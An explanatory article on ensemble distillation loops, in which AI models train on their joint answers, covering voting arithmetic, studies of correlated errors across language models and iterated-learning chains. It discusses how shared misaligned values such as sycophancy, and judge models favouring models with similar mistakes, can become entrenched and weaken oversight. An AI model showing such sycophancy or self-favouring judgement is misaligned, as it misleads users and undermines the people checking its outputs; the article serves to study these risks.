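# Ensemble distillation loops and the entrenchment of shared misalignment

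## What an ensemble distillation loop is and when a shared error persists in it

An ensemble distillation loop trains several AI models on answers they produce together. The models answer a set of questions jointly, each model trains on the joint answers, and the cycle repeats. Such a loop is attractive because several models together often answer better than any one of them, and because people who could write or check training answers are slow and expensive. Disagreement among the models can help the loop correct mistakes, but when they all agree on a wrong answer, nothing inside the loop marks it as wrong. It is an open question whether errors and unwanted values that all the models share become permanent in this way, and what source outside the loop could remove them.

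### Training, students and teachers

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far. It writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, called parameters, to make some target text more probable. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) describes two stages of training. In pre-training, the model learns to predict missing or upcoming words in a huge amount of text, and the text itself supplies the right answers. In fine-tuning, developers adapt this model to particular tasks with a smaller set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers.

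The target can come from a model. Xiao and Zhu also describe self-training, an older method in which developers build a first classifier from a little labelled data, use it to label a large amount of unlabelled data, and train on the result. A pseudo-label is a label that comes from a model instead of a person or a measurement. In an ensemble distillation loop, every target is a pseudo-label unless the developers mix in other kinds.

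Distillation means training one model, the student, to reproduce the output of another, the teacher. The teacher can also be a group of models. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) trained ten speech-recognition networks that differed only in their random starting values, averaged their predictions, and trained one network of the same size on the averages. A single network trained without distillation classified 58.9% of short stretches of sound correctly. The ten together reached 61.1%, and the distilled network reached 60.8%.

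Hinton and colleagues trained their student on "soft targets", the teacher's full set of probabilities, including the small ones for wrong answers. These probabilities carry a lot of information about how the teacher generalises. In a test on handwritten digits, they removed every 3 from the student's training set. After they corrected a single number, the student's bias against answering "3", it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. So a student can acquire its teacher's behaviour on kinds of input that were missing from its training set, and the method doesn't restrict this to good behaviour.

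*A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) gives the standard training loss at each token as H(q) + KL(q‖π), where q is the teacher's distribution over next tokens and π is the student's. H(q) does not depend on the student, so training minimizes the KL term, which measures how far the student is from the teacher and is zero exactly when the two distributions match. The loss is therefore lowest when the student imitates the teacher perfectly, whatever the quality of the teacher. When the student can see only the teacher's text and not its probabilities, it trains on the written answers as if they were correct.

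### Ensembles and why they help

An ensemble is a group of models that answer together, and an aggregator is the rule that combines their outputs into one. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Multiple Large Language Models*, sort existing rules by when they act. Some act before any model answers, using a router to send the question to the model most likely to do well. Others act while the answer is being written, most often by averaging the models' probabilities for each next token. The widest variety of rules act on finished answers. The aggregator can take a majority vote, which for free text means choosing the answer most similar to the others. It can also have models score all the answers and keep the best, or give a selection of answers to another model, which writes a new one. Debate, in which the models read one another's answers and revise their own, also works on finished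 answers.

The case for ensembles depends on their members making errors independently, meaning that one model's error on a question makes an error by the others neither more nor less likely. If three such models each get 20% of yes-or-no questions wrong, a majority vote is wrong only when at least two of them err on the same question, which happens on 10.4% of questions. With eleven such models, the vote is wrong on about 1.2% of questions. The Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785, is based on this reasoning. If the three models always err on the same questions, the vote is wrong 20% of the time, and adding more models that err on those same questions does not reduce the error rate.

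The same holds for averages of numerical estimates. Each member's error is b + eᵢ, where b is a bias that all members share and eᵢ is the member's own random deviation. Averaging over many members brings the mean of the deviations towards zero but leaves b unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) treats the absence of bias as essential to the result for averages, and as its most suspicious assumption. It also explains that one voter's error raises the probability that the others err too, even if they never communicate, because they share evidence, concepts and methods. Language models also have many common influences, such as overlapping training text, but only measurement can show how strongly their errors correlate.

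### The loop, step by step

Feng, Panaganti and colleagues (2026), in *The Single-Multi Evolution Loop for Self-Improving Model Collaboration Systems*, give a procedure that comes close to the pure form of the loop:

1. Start with a pool of models, the members, and a set of questions.
2. For each question, let the members produce one joint answer through the aggregator.
3. Store each question with its joint answer as a training example.
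4. Fine-tune every member separately on the stored examples.
5. Return to step 2 with the updated members.

One pass through steps 2 to 4 is a round. Feng and colleagues ran three rounds by default, with pools of three models, and tried routing, debate, averaging token probabilities, and merging the models' parameters into a single network. They trained the router on scores of the members' answers and used a separate development set to decide which models to keep. These are outside anchors, meaning signals that the loop's own output does not determine. Everything below concerns a loop without outside anchors, because a shared error is most likely to survive there.

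### When every member agrees

A fixed point of a loop is a state that another round leaves unchanged. If the aggregator keeps any unanimous answer and students copy their targets exactly, then every state in which all members agree on every question is a fixed point, whether their answers are right or wrong.

If all members answer question x with y, the aggregator returns y, so the training example for x is y. Each member copies it and answers y again in the next round. The same holds for every other question.

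Truth appears nowhere in this argument. Nor does the number of members: a thousand models that agree are as stuck as two.

Philosophers of probability call the required property unanimity preservation. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, define it as the requirement that if all individuals hold the same opinions, those become the collective opinions. Weighted and unweighted averages satisfy it. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) notes that the geometric average, which it calls logarithmic pooling, does too. Majority voting, routing and selection by score satisfy it for answers, because each can only return an answer that some member gave. Debate and rewriting do not guarantee it, because a model composes a new text at the end, although little would prompt a change when no member has given a different answer. Merging parameters does not guarantee it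 either, because the merged network is a new function and may answer differently from all the models that went into it.

Dietrich and List find the axiom compelling as a matter of fair procedure but possibly problematic as a guide to truth. One reason is that if three experts each arrive at a probability of 0.7 from separate private evidence, the pooled evidence supports more than 0.7. Multiplying their probabilities, then rescaling so that they sum to one, gives about 0.93. This rule violates the axiom, but it still doesn't correct a unanimous error, because it strengthens a shared leaning and leaves shared certainty unchanged.

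The premise that a student copies its teacher exactly is the weaker one. Hinton and colleagues observed that small networks usually cannot match their soft targets, and Song and Zheng review evidence that a student can end up worse when its teacher is too much more capable. In long answers, a student that departs from the teacher's text early must also continue from words the teacher never wrote. In the worst case, the total error from a small error rate then grows with the square of the answer's length.

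Whether imperfect copying removes a shared error depends on the direction in which the copies err. Hinton and colleagues found that mixing some true labels into the training made the student's misses fall towards the correct answer, but true labels come from outside the loop. Without them, the misses follow whatever the student finds easy to learn. *Multi-source Transfer Learning with Convolutional Neural Networks for Lung Pattern Analysis* (2016), which distilled an ensemble of image classifiers into one network, notes that the student learns to make mistakes similar to the ensemble's, and would probably have made them anyway when training on ordinary labels, given its lower capacity. If teacher and student are prone to the same mistake, imperfect copying does little to remove it.

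### Averaging and voting in a toy loop

Whether slips matter depends on how the loop responds to a small disturbance. A fixed point is stable if the loop returns to it, unstable if the loop moves further away, and neutral if the loop stays where the disturbance put it. A toy example, which doesn't model any real system, illustrates all three cases.

Suppose a question has one true and one false answer, and three members give the false answer with probabilities 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 each time they are asked. The aggregator averages these probabilities, and every member copies the average exactly. After one round all three are at 0.6 and stay there, so they no longer disagree, but their mean error is unchanged. Every common value is a neutral fixed point, so a group moved from 0.6 to 0.55 would stay at 0.55. Unequal weights change the value the members converge on but cannot bring it below the best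 member's 0.3, and choosing weights that favour the best member requires knowing which one it is.

Under majority vote the picture changes. Let three identical members each give the false answer with probability p, independently on each occasion, and let all of them learn to give it as often as the vote does. The vote comes out false if all three draws are false (probability p³) or exactly two are (probability 3p²(1 − p)), so

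p′ = p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 3p² − 2p³.

| Round | Averaging, from 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 | Majority vote, from 0.6 | Majority vote, from 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | mean 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.600 for all | 0.648 | 0.352 |
| 2 | 0.600 | 0.716 | 0.284 |
| 3 | 0.600 | 0.803 | 0.197 |
| 4 | 0.600 | 0.899 | 0.101 |
| 5 | 0.600 | 0.972 | 0.028 |

The formula is well known from mathematical models of politics. Galam (2008), in *Sociophysics*, derived it for hierarchies in which groups of three elect a representative, the representatives form new groups of three, and so on upwards; a party with 43% support at the bottom disappears within seven levels. *Ratio-Dependent Contrarian Activation in Opinion Dynamics* (2026) uses it for a setting closer to the loop, in which people meet in random groups of three and all adopt their group's majority opinion. The map has fixed points at 0, 1/2 and 1. Their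 stability depends on the map's slope, 6p(1 − p), which is the factor by which a round multiplies a small disturbance. *Opinion Dynamics and Unifying Principles* (2022) gives the slope at these points as 0, 3/2 and 0. The two unanimous states are therefore stable, and the even split is a tipping point from which the group moves towards unanimity on one side or the other.

Majority voting corrects copying errors as efficiently when the consensus is wrong as when it is right. If all members start out certain of the false answer and a faulty round of training lowers the probability they give it to 0.95, the next vote raises it to 0.993 and the one after that to 0.9998. Averaging would have left it at 0.95, and a long run of slips in the same direction could move the members far from the false answer.

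Averaging can still lead to unanimity if members train on a limited number of sampled answers, say twenty per question. The share of false answers in the sample will differ from 0.6 by chance, and the members learn to reproduce the sample's share. Over successive rounds the share drifts until it reaches 0 or 1, where sampling can no longer change it. Because the expected change in each round is zero, the probability that all members end up giving the false answer equals the starting share, 0.6.

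The rule for breaking ties can also decide the outcome. Galam's groups of four can tie, and if ties always go against one side, that side must start with about 77% support to win. By the same arithmetic, a loop of four members that broke ties in favour of the false answer would entrench that answer if it started with more than about 23% support.

The formula behind Condorcet's optimism also produces the runaway error, because majority voting improves accuracy on questions where each member is more often right than wrong and worsens it where each is more often wrong. Suppose members answer eight of ten questions correctly with probability 0.7 and the other two with probability 0.3. Their average accuracy is 62%. Repeated voting and copying raise it to 80%, as members come to answer the eight correctly every time and the two incorrectly every time. A developer who watched only the overall score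 would see steady improvement while the error rate on those two questions rose from 70% to 100%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a parallel result for ever larger juries. Under realistic assumptions, the majority's chance of being right approaches the share of cases in which the circumstances favour the truth, plus half of those in which they favour neither side, and so stays short of certainty.

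### Persistence, amplification and spread

"Entrenchment" can mean three different things, and experiments that measure one may provide little evidence about the others. An error persists if it is as frequent after a round as before. It is amplified if it becomes more frequent across the group. It spreads if members that rarely made it start making it more often.

In the toy loop, averaging makes the shared error persist and spread but does not amplify it. The mean error rate stays at 0.6, while the best member's rate rises from 0.3 to 0.6 and the worst member's falls from 0.9 to 0.6. Voting among identical members amplifies the error but can't spread it, because they all have the same error rate already. When the members are unequal, a single vote both amplifies and spreads the error. The vote has a 0.666 chance of coming out false, which is above the group's mean, and every member moves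 to that rate.

When only some members have a trait, meaning a measurable behavioural tendency, the result depends on whether the loop averages their outputs or takes a majority vote. If one member of three always shows the trait and the others never do, averaging gives all three a frequency of one third, whereas a vote removes the trait in one round. If two of the three always show it, a vote gives it to the third permanently. Feng and colleagues warn that one member of a pool might be malicious or compromised. Majority voting partly protects against a trait spreading from such a member, but it does not protect against a trait that every member already has in the first round.

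### Errors of fact and misaligned values

Misalignment is a tendency to pursue or express aims that a model's developers and users do not want. The toy arithmetic applies to misalignment as well as to a false date or a wrong sum, since p can be the frequency of either. Someone can detect a wrong sum with a calculator and a faulty program by running it, regardless of how many models agree, but most questions of value have no comparable test.

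Some philosophers would go further and deny that there is a correct answer to check against. Jury theorems assume that one option is correct independently of the vote, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes is controversial for moral judgements. It adds that the assumption doesn't require grand moral truths, since a standard that society agreed on before the vote would be enough. What developers and users want from a model can serve as this standard, because it is a fact about people that exists before the first round. But somebody has to ask them, because the members' shared opinion of what people want is another joint output and can be wrong in the same way as any other.

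Misaligned values are also plausibly harder to dislodge than factual errors. A factual error usually shows up as a wrong answer to a particular question, which another member's answer can contradict. A trait such as sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they would like to hear, is a slight bias across thousands of answers, none of which need be false. An aggregator that compares answers one question at a time may not detect this bias, and if it uses a model to score the answers, that model may well share it. The toy loop cannot establish that values are harder to dislodge, because it has one question, two answers and members that learn perfectly, while real students start with preferences of their own.

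## How often different language models make the same mistake

The toy loop started from assumed error rates. In real ensembles, the members' errors coincide far more often than they would if they were independent, even when different companies built the models. Questions that most members get wrong are much more common than questions on which all of them give the same wrong answer. In two of the tests below, a majority vote was wrong on 16% and 28% of questions, but all the models gave the same wrong answer on less than 3%.

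### Two models and a false claim

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied the simplest case, in which two models judge the same claims separately. They defined false agreement as the share of false claims that both models accept as true. They used 15 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) from five families, with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters. Across five datasets, this gave 498 combinations of a model pair and a dataset.

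Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of false claims that each model accepts. If the errors were independent, both models would accept a share p₁p₂. The covariance of the errors is the actual share that both accept minus p₁p₂. Dividing it by the standard deviations of the two errors, which are √(p₁(1 − p₁)) and √(p₂(1 − p₂)), gives their correlation ρ. Rearranging gives

false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁))√(p₂(1 − p₂)).

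The first term is the overlap that would occur by chance, and the second is the overlap that correlation adds. Some invented error rates show how the two combine:

| Error rates of the two models | ρ | Overlap by chance | Added by correlation | False agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 20% | 0 | 4.0% | 0 | 4.0% |
| 20% and 20% | 0.36 | 4.0% | 5.8% | 9.8% |
| 20% and 20% | 0.26 | 4.0% | 4.2% | 8.2% |
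| 20% and 25% | 0.26 | 5.0% | 4.5% | 9.5% |

False agreement cannot exceed the error rate of the more accurate model, so it is at most 20% in the first three rows.

Gorbett and colleagues read each model's verdict from the probability it gave to answering "Yes" when asked whether a claim was true. They also read it with a probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled claims to tell true from false using the numbers the network computes internally. Pairs of probes jointly accepted 9.1% of false claims, compared with 13.3% for pairs of outputs, after an adjustment that made "true" verdicts equally common in both. Nearly all of the improvement came from the chance term, which fell from 9.3% to 5.4% because the probes were more accurate. The correlation term fell only from 4.0% to 3.7%. So beyond chance, the models' errors overlap about as much in their internal representations as in their answers.

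### Mixing model families

Gorbett and colleagues found that combining models from different families, such as Llama and Qwen, lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but lowered false agreement only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of probe, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

The last two rows of the table show how this can happen. Correlation accounts for only about half of false agreement, and pairing a model with a slightly less accurate one can cancel most of the benefit of lower correlation. Lower accuracy was part of the explanation here. Two of the five families contained only one model each, and those two models were less accurate than average and appeared only in mixed pairs. When Gorbett and colleagues left them out, mixing families lowered false agreement by one percentage point with the first type of probe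 and not at all with the second. That reduction disappeared when they compared only models of similar size.

Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%. Anyone assembling an ensemble would therefore learn much more from measuring the candidate models' shared errors than from checking who developed each model.

### Looking for shared errors without an answer key

Measuring false agreement requires knowing which claims are false, and that information isn't available in a loop without outside anchors. Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial substitute, which they call the consistency floor. It uses pairs of claims in which exactly one must be true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A model that accepts both must have made an error, and we can tell this without doing the arithmetic. If two models each accept both claims, they have accepted the same false claim.

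Suppose two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 such pairs, and in 6 of those 10 they also both accept the true one. False agreement is then 10% and the floor is 6%. In the other four pairs, at least one model rejected the true claim. When both models reject it, accepting the false "larger" and rejecting the true "smaller", Gorbett and colleagues call the error a shared flip. Shared flips are consistent, so a contradiction check can't detect them. No other analysis of the verdicts alone can detect them either, because the same verdicts would be correct if the other claim in the pair were the true one.

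The share of false agreement that the floor accounts for varies widely. For the models' outputs, it was 30% to 78% on four datasets, after a correction for the models' tendency to answer "Yes". For one type of probe, trained on both claims of each pair, it was only 5% on a set of reading-comprehension questions, where 73% of the shared errors were shared flips. Training on both claims pushes a probe towards consistent answers, including consistently wrong ones. An ensemble distillation loop that rewarded consistency could plausibly do the same to its members, which would lower the floor without removing the shared errors.

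Low confidence can also help identify shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues ranked the claims that both probes accepted by how close the less confident probe was to rejecting them. Of the 10% closest to rejection, 23% were false, compared with 10% of all jointly accepted claims. A loop could use this ranking to choose which agreed answers to send for checking. However, most of the flagged claims were true, and the probes themselves needed human labels.

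### Errors of the majority and errors of all

With more than two models, it matters how many of them share the error. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. The best model scored 90.5%, but a majority vote scored only 84.3%.

The vote was wrong on 48 questions, and at least one model had the right answer on 43 of them. On average, 87% of the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option.

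If all 15 models copied the vote perfectly, a single round would raise their average accuracy from 74.6% to 84.3%, but it would make the four best models worse. The number of questions that no model answers correctly would also rise from 5 to 48. At least one model had answered each of the 43 added questions correctly before the vote replaced its answer.

Even the five questions that every model missed are doubtful evidence of a shared misconception. For two of them, the correct option was "both" or "none", and the models tended to choose more concrete options instead. One relied on a document that the prompt didn't include, one was ambiguous, and one concerned a contested doctrine.

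In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) found a similar ratio with a different task. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label for each of the 1,000 items was the majority view of 100 people. The models' majority vote was wrong on 28% of items. All nine models were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), but they gave the same wrong label on only 29 of these and split between the two wrong labels on the other 22.

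All nine models shared only 29 errors from the start, and a loop that preserves unanimous answers would keep every one of them. These errors also limit what a developer can gain by training only on unanimous answers. The models were unanimous on 319 items, so about one unanimous answer in eleven was wrong. Kohli calculates that independent judges of the same accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02% of unanimous answers.

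### When every model fails

No router or vote can correctly answer a question that every model in the pool gets wrong. Larger pools should have fewer such questions, but there seems to be a limit to how much adding models helps. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 competition mathematics problems, and all 67 failed on the same 17 (5.2%). In a test of 18 models on 63 hard programming problems, all 18 failed on the same 5.

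Chen shows that the correlation between pairs of models, the usual statistic, doesn't determine how often all of them fail together. Three models can each be wrong half the time, with errors uncorrelated in every pair, and all fail together on either a quarter of questions or none. They fail together on a quarter if either exactly one model or all three are wrong on each question, with the four possible cases equally common. They never all fail together if either none or exactly two are wrong on each question, again with four equally common cases.

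A simple model of common failure explains why adding language models to an ensemble eventually stops helping. Suppose every language model fails on a share π of questions, and each errs independently with probability a on the rest. With m language models, the share of questions on which all fail is π + (1 − π)aᵐ. If π is 5% and a is 20%, this share is 5.8% for three language models and 5.0% for fifteen. Chen's data fit this model better than they fit standard statistical models based on pairs, which predicted that all 67 language models would fail on about 2% of the mathematics problems.

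Question format had a large effect. Chen found that none of 130 multiple-choice questions in graduate-level science were missed by all 52 models. When the models had to answer 79 such questions without seeing the options, they all failed on 10. With options available, at least one model in a large pool is likely to pick the right one, if only by luck. This suggests that multiple-choice tests understate how often an ensemble writing free text has no correct answer to learn from. These counts are small, though, and some failures may be grading errors. Chen warns that the automatic grading of the mathematics and code is sensitive to how a program extracts the final answer, and a panel of language models graded the free-text science answers.

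### How many votes a panel is worth

Researchers often express error correlation as an effective number of votes. If k judges have an average error correlation ρ, they carry about as much information as k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent judges. The average correlation in Kohli's panel was 0.391, so its nine judges provided 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, effective votes. Under this formula, adding more judges with the same average correlation could never raise that number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

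Different prompts barely changed the result, and asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more correlated. Model family made little difference here too, and the three most correlated pairs all combined models from different companies. Excluding one unstable method, replacing the simple vote with statistical methods that weight the judges closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved.

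A panel worth only about two effective votes can still do better than a single model. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling for online shops, 21 combinations of model and prompt were worth about 2.6 votes, yet the panel outperformed every member. Kohli's panel matched its best member on one dataset and did worse on three others. The relative strength of the members probably explains part of the difference between such results. In the Colombian test, many weaker models could outvote a few strong ones. Chen found that groups of three models of similar quality outperformed three answers from the best model by an average of 2.7 percentage points. The exact vote counts shouldn't be applied to other ensembles, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) gives the same caution about its own panel of ten judges based on five small models.

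### Why the errors are shared

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked for the causes of shared mistakes in two public collections of multiple-choice results. In the collection with 71 models, two models that both missed a question gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In the collection with 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

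In the larger collection, coming from the same company added about 7 percentage points to a pair's agreement on wrong answers, and having the same base architecture added about 8. Traits can also pass from one model to another when the two share a base model. More accurate models agreed more often on their wrong answers, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and architecture.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) reached the same conclusion using a measure of how often two models agree. The measure subtracts the agreement expected by chance given the models' accuracies, and counts different wrong answers as disagreement. They compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers, and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. Models in the Colombian test also clustered by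 capability rather than by vendor.

The reason capability has this effect is less clear. As models improve, the easy, accidental errors may disappear first, leaving questions that are hard for everyone. Gorbett and colleagues think shared difficulty probably contributes. Yet Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, and in Kohli's test an item's difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed about it, explained just 7% of the panel's shortfall on the main dataset. These findings are compatible if some questions mislead models without being hard for people. Overlapping training data could produce such questions, but companies rarely disclose their data, so the comparisons can't separate this cause from others. To do that, researchers would need models trained with known amounts of overlap.

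Similarity also reduces what models can learn from each other. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on labels from smaller ones, using 12 pairs and 15 tasks, and the larger models improved more where the two had made different mistakes. This relationship weakened but remained after they controlled for the difference in accuracy. A loop that makes its models more alike may therefore exhaust what they can learn from each other.

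### Shared preferences

None of these measurements concerns a misaligned value. The closest evidence comes from questions with no single right answer, where models can't be agreeing just because they are all correct. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models 100 open-ended questions, such as requests for a metaphor about time, and collected 50 answers to each question from every model. Answers from different models had average scores for similarity in meaning between 0.71 and 0.82. They warn that an ensemble of such models may have little real diversity.

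Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute how much can be concluded from these scores. Answers to the same question resemble each other in topic and format even when they express different ideas, and 20% to 32% of such pairs scored above 0.8, the threshold for strong similarity. Jiang and colleagues' pairs passed that threshold two to three times as often, so topic and format don't explain all of the similarity, but there were no human answers for comparison.

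Schaeffer and colleagues found that 80.5% of 750 answers from 15 newer models used the metaphor of time as a river. The share was 90.2% in answers that Jiang and colleagues had collected from 43 other models. The rest contained many rarer metaphors. A majority vote would choose the river almost every time, and ensemble members trained on the result would learn to drop the alternatives.

Judgements of quality are closer to values than metaphors are, and models share errors in these judgements too. When Kohli's nine judges chose the better of two answers, their votes amounted to 1.99 effective votes. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well applicants' résumés fitted job descriptions. Between models of average accuracy from different companies, deviations from human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. Some of this correlation may be an artefact, because an erratic human rating makes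 all the models appear to deviate in the same direction.

Such shared judgements matter most when a model is the aggregator and selects the answers that other models will train on. Goel and colleagues found that nine judge models all gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. Jiang and colleagues found that models' scores matched human ratings less well when answers were of similar overall quality but people differed in which they preferred. An aggregator with these tendencies could favour a shared error over a correct answer from an unusual member of the ensemble. It could also favour a single preference where people's preferences vary.

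## Chains of learners, from people to language models

The toy loop left out the preferences a learner brings to its training. Psychologists and linguists have studied their effect in a simpler process, iterated learning, in which each learner learns from the output of someone who learned in the same way. Children, for example, learn a language from parents who learned it as children. *Iterated Learning* (Smith, 2025) traces the experimental method to the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who in 1932 asked people to reproduce a story or picture from memory and gave each reproduction to the next person. In one of his chains, an owl had turned into a cat after 20 reproductions (Chazelle and Wang, *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning*, 2016).

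A chain with one learner per generation resembles an ensemble distillation loop with a single member. It has many rounds but no aggregator, so it can show how repeated learning affects an error, but not how a group of learners would affect it.

### Learners who sample from their beliefs

Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, worked out where such a chain ends if the learners follow Bayes' rule. All learners start with the same prior P(h), a probability for every hypothesis h. After seeing data d, a learner updates the probability of h to the posterior P(h|d), which is proportional to P(d|h)P(h). Griffiths and Kalish recommend thinking of the prior as the amount of evidence a learner would need before adopting a hypothesis. The prior covers everything that makes a hypothesis easy or hard to adopt, including limited memory and experience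 with other data. For a language model about to be fine-tuned, it would include the effects of pre-training.

A learner must also use the posterior to choose a hypothesis. A sampler chooses at random according to the posterior, so a hypothesis with a posterior probability of 0.7 has a 70% chance of being chosen. The learner then produces data from the chosen hypothesis, and the next learner sees only those data.

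Griffiths and Kalish proved that in a chain of samplers, the probability that a learner holds a hypothesis approaches the prior probability of that hypothesis. The chain is a Markov chain, meaning that each learner's hypothesis depends on the previous learner's and on nothing earlier. Its counterpart to a fixed point is a stationary distribution, a set of probabilities that another generation leaves unchanged. To see that the prior is stationary, suppose that the teacher holds each hypothesis h with probability P(h). The student then sees data d with probability P(d) = Σₕ P(d|h)P(h), and ends up with hypothesis h′ with probability

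Σ_d P(h′|d)P(d) = Σ_d P(d|h′)P(h′) = P(h′).

The first step is Bayes' rule. The second holds because the probabilities of all possible data under h′ add up to one. So if the teacher's hypothesis follows the prior, the student's does too.

The chain converges to the prior from any starting point, as long as it can eventually reach every hypothesis from every other and doesn't cycle through them in a fixed order. The intuition is that the original data enter the chain only once, whereas the prior influences every generation. The amount of data per learner affects how fast the chain converges but not what it converges to.

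The exception is a chain in which the data always identify the teacher's hypothesis. Every learner then copies the teacher exactly, so the first hypothesis never changes. The same exact copying made every unanimous state a fixed point in the toy loop. If the data are even slightly ambiguous or noisy, the hypotheses in a chain of samplers eventually stop depending on the first one.

### Two answers and two kinds of learner

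Suppose a question has a false answer F and a true answer T, and the learners share a prior of 0.6 for F and 0.4 for T. Each learner sees one example from the previous learner. The example matches the previous learner's answer with probability 0.8 and shows the other answer otherwise.

For a sampler, the calculation goes as follows:

1. After an example of F, the posterior for F is (0.8 × 0.6)/(0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4) = 0.48/0.56 = 0.857.
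2. After an example of T, it is (0.2 × 0.6)/(0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.4) = 0.12/0.44 = 0.273.
3. The student of a teacher who holds F therefore adopts F with probability 0.8 × 0.857 + 0.2 × 0.273 = 0.740.
4. The student of a teacher who holds T adopts F with probability 0.2 × 0.857 + 0.8 × 0.273 = 0.390.
5. If the teacher holds F with probability x, the student holds it with probability 0.740x + 0.390(1 − x). This equals x when x = 0.6, which is the prior.

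A maximiser always adopts the hypothesis with the highest posterior. With 80% reliable examples, it adopts F after an example of F and T after an example of T, because 0.273 is below one half. It therefore switches away from the teacher's answer 20% of the time. Because switches are equally likely in both directions, the chain ends at 0.5, and the prior has no effect.

If the examples are only 55% reliable, the posterior for F is 0.33/0.51 = 0.647 after an F example and 0.27/0.49 = 0.551 after a T example. Both exceed one half, so the maximiser adopts F whichever example it receives. This happens whenever the examples' reliability is below the prior probability of the favoured answer, here 0.6. In a chain of samplers, the probability of adopting F still converges to 0.6.

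The table gives the probability that a learner holds the false answer when the first teacher holds the true one.

| Generation | Samplers, 80% reliable | Samplers, 55% reliable | Maximisers, 80% reliable | Maximisers, 55% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (teacher) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.390 | 0.594 | 0.200 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.526 | 0.600 | 0.320 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.574 | 0.600 | 0.392 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.597 | 0.600 | 0.461 | 1 |
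| Long run | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.500 | 1 |

Many training examples have no bearing on a given question, and a maximiser that gets no evidence always picks the answer its prior favours, here F. Suppose that half of the examples fit both answers equally well and the rest are 80% reliable. The chance of switching from T to F is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, while the chance of switching back is only 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. In the long run 0.6/0.7, or 86%, of learners hold the false answer. By Griffiths and Kalish's formula, the result is the same for any prior on F between 0.5 and 0.8, so even learners who favour F by 51 to 49 end at 86%.

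### Weak biases with strong effects

Dowman, Kirby and Griffiths found the same effect in *Innateness and Culture in the Evolution of Language*, using a model of how languages become regular. Each language in the model assigns each of four meanings to one of four classes, much as real languages assign verbs to conjugations. Four of the 256 possible languages are fully regular, with all meanings in one class. Dowman and colleagues gave the learners a slight preference for regularity, so that a fully regular language had about 1.7 times the prior probability of one with every meaning in a different class. The four regular languages together had about 2% of the prior probability.

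These four languages ended up with 58% of the total probability in a chain of maximisers who each saw ten examples, with 5% noise. With six examples per learner their share was 70%, and with three it was 84%. A chain of samplers would have left their share at 2%. Dowman and colleagues report that the strength of the preference often made no difference to the outcome, and that its ranking of the languages mattered most. When all languages were equally probable beforehand, no kind of language came to dominate.

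*Simplicity and Specificity in Language* applies this to linguistics, arguing that a property nearly all languages share need not reflect a strong constraint in speakers' minds. AI developers have a similar reason for caution, because a barely measurable preference in a model may not stay small over many rounds of training.

Small neural networks can amplify biases in this way too, even though nobody programs Bayes' rule into them. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) reviews a simulation by Carcassi, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik in which 300 generations, each with ten networks, learned quantifiers (words such as "some" and "most"). Individual networks learned monotone quantifiers more easily. "At least three" is monotone because, if it is true of some group, it stays true when the group grows. The simulation started with random quantifiers, and over the generations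 the networks came to use monotone ones.

### Chains of people

Psychologists tested the prediction on 288 undergraduates in 2007, using a task for which earlier research had shown people's bias. Each participant saw a horizontal bar and adjusted a slider to guess the height of a matching vertical bar. In 50 training trials, the computer showed the correct height after each guess. The participant then made 50 more guesses without feedback, and these guesses became the "correct" heights for the next person, who didn't know where they came from.

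The researchers ran 32 chains of nine people. The first person in each chain learned one of four relationships: height rising in proportion to width, height falling as width rose, a U-shaped curve, or random pairs. In 28 chains, height ended up rising in a straight line with width, usually within a few generations. Eight of those chains had started with that relationship, so 20 of the 24 that started with another one had switched to it. Three chains settled on the falling line, and one hadn't settled by the ninth person.

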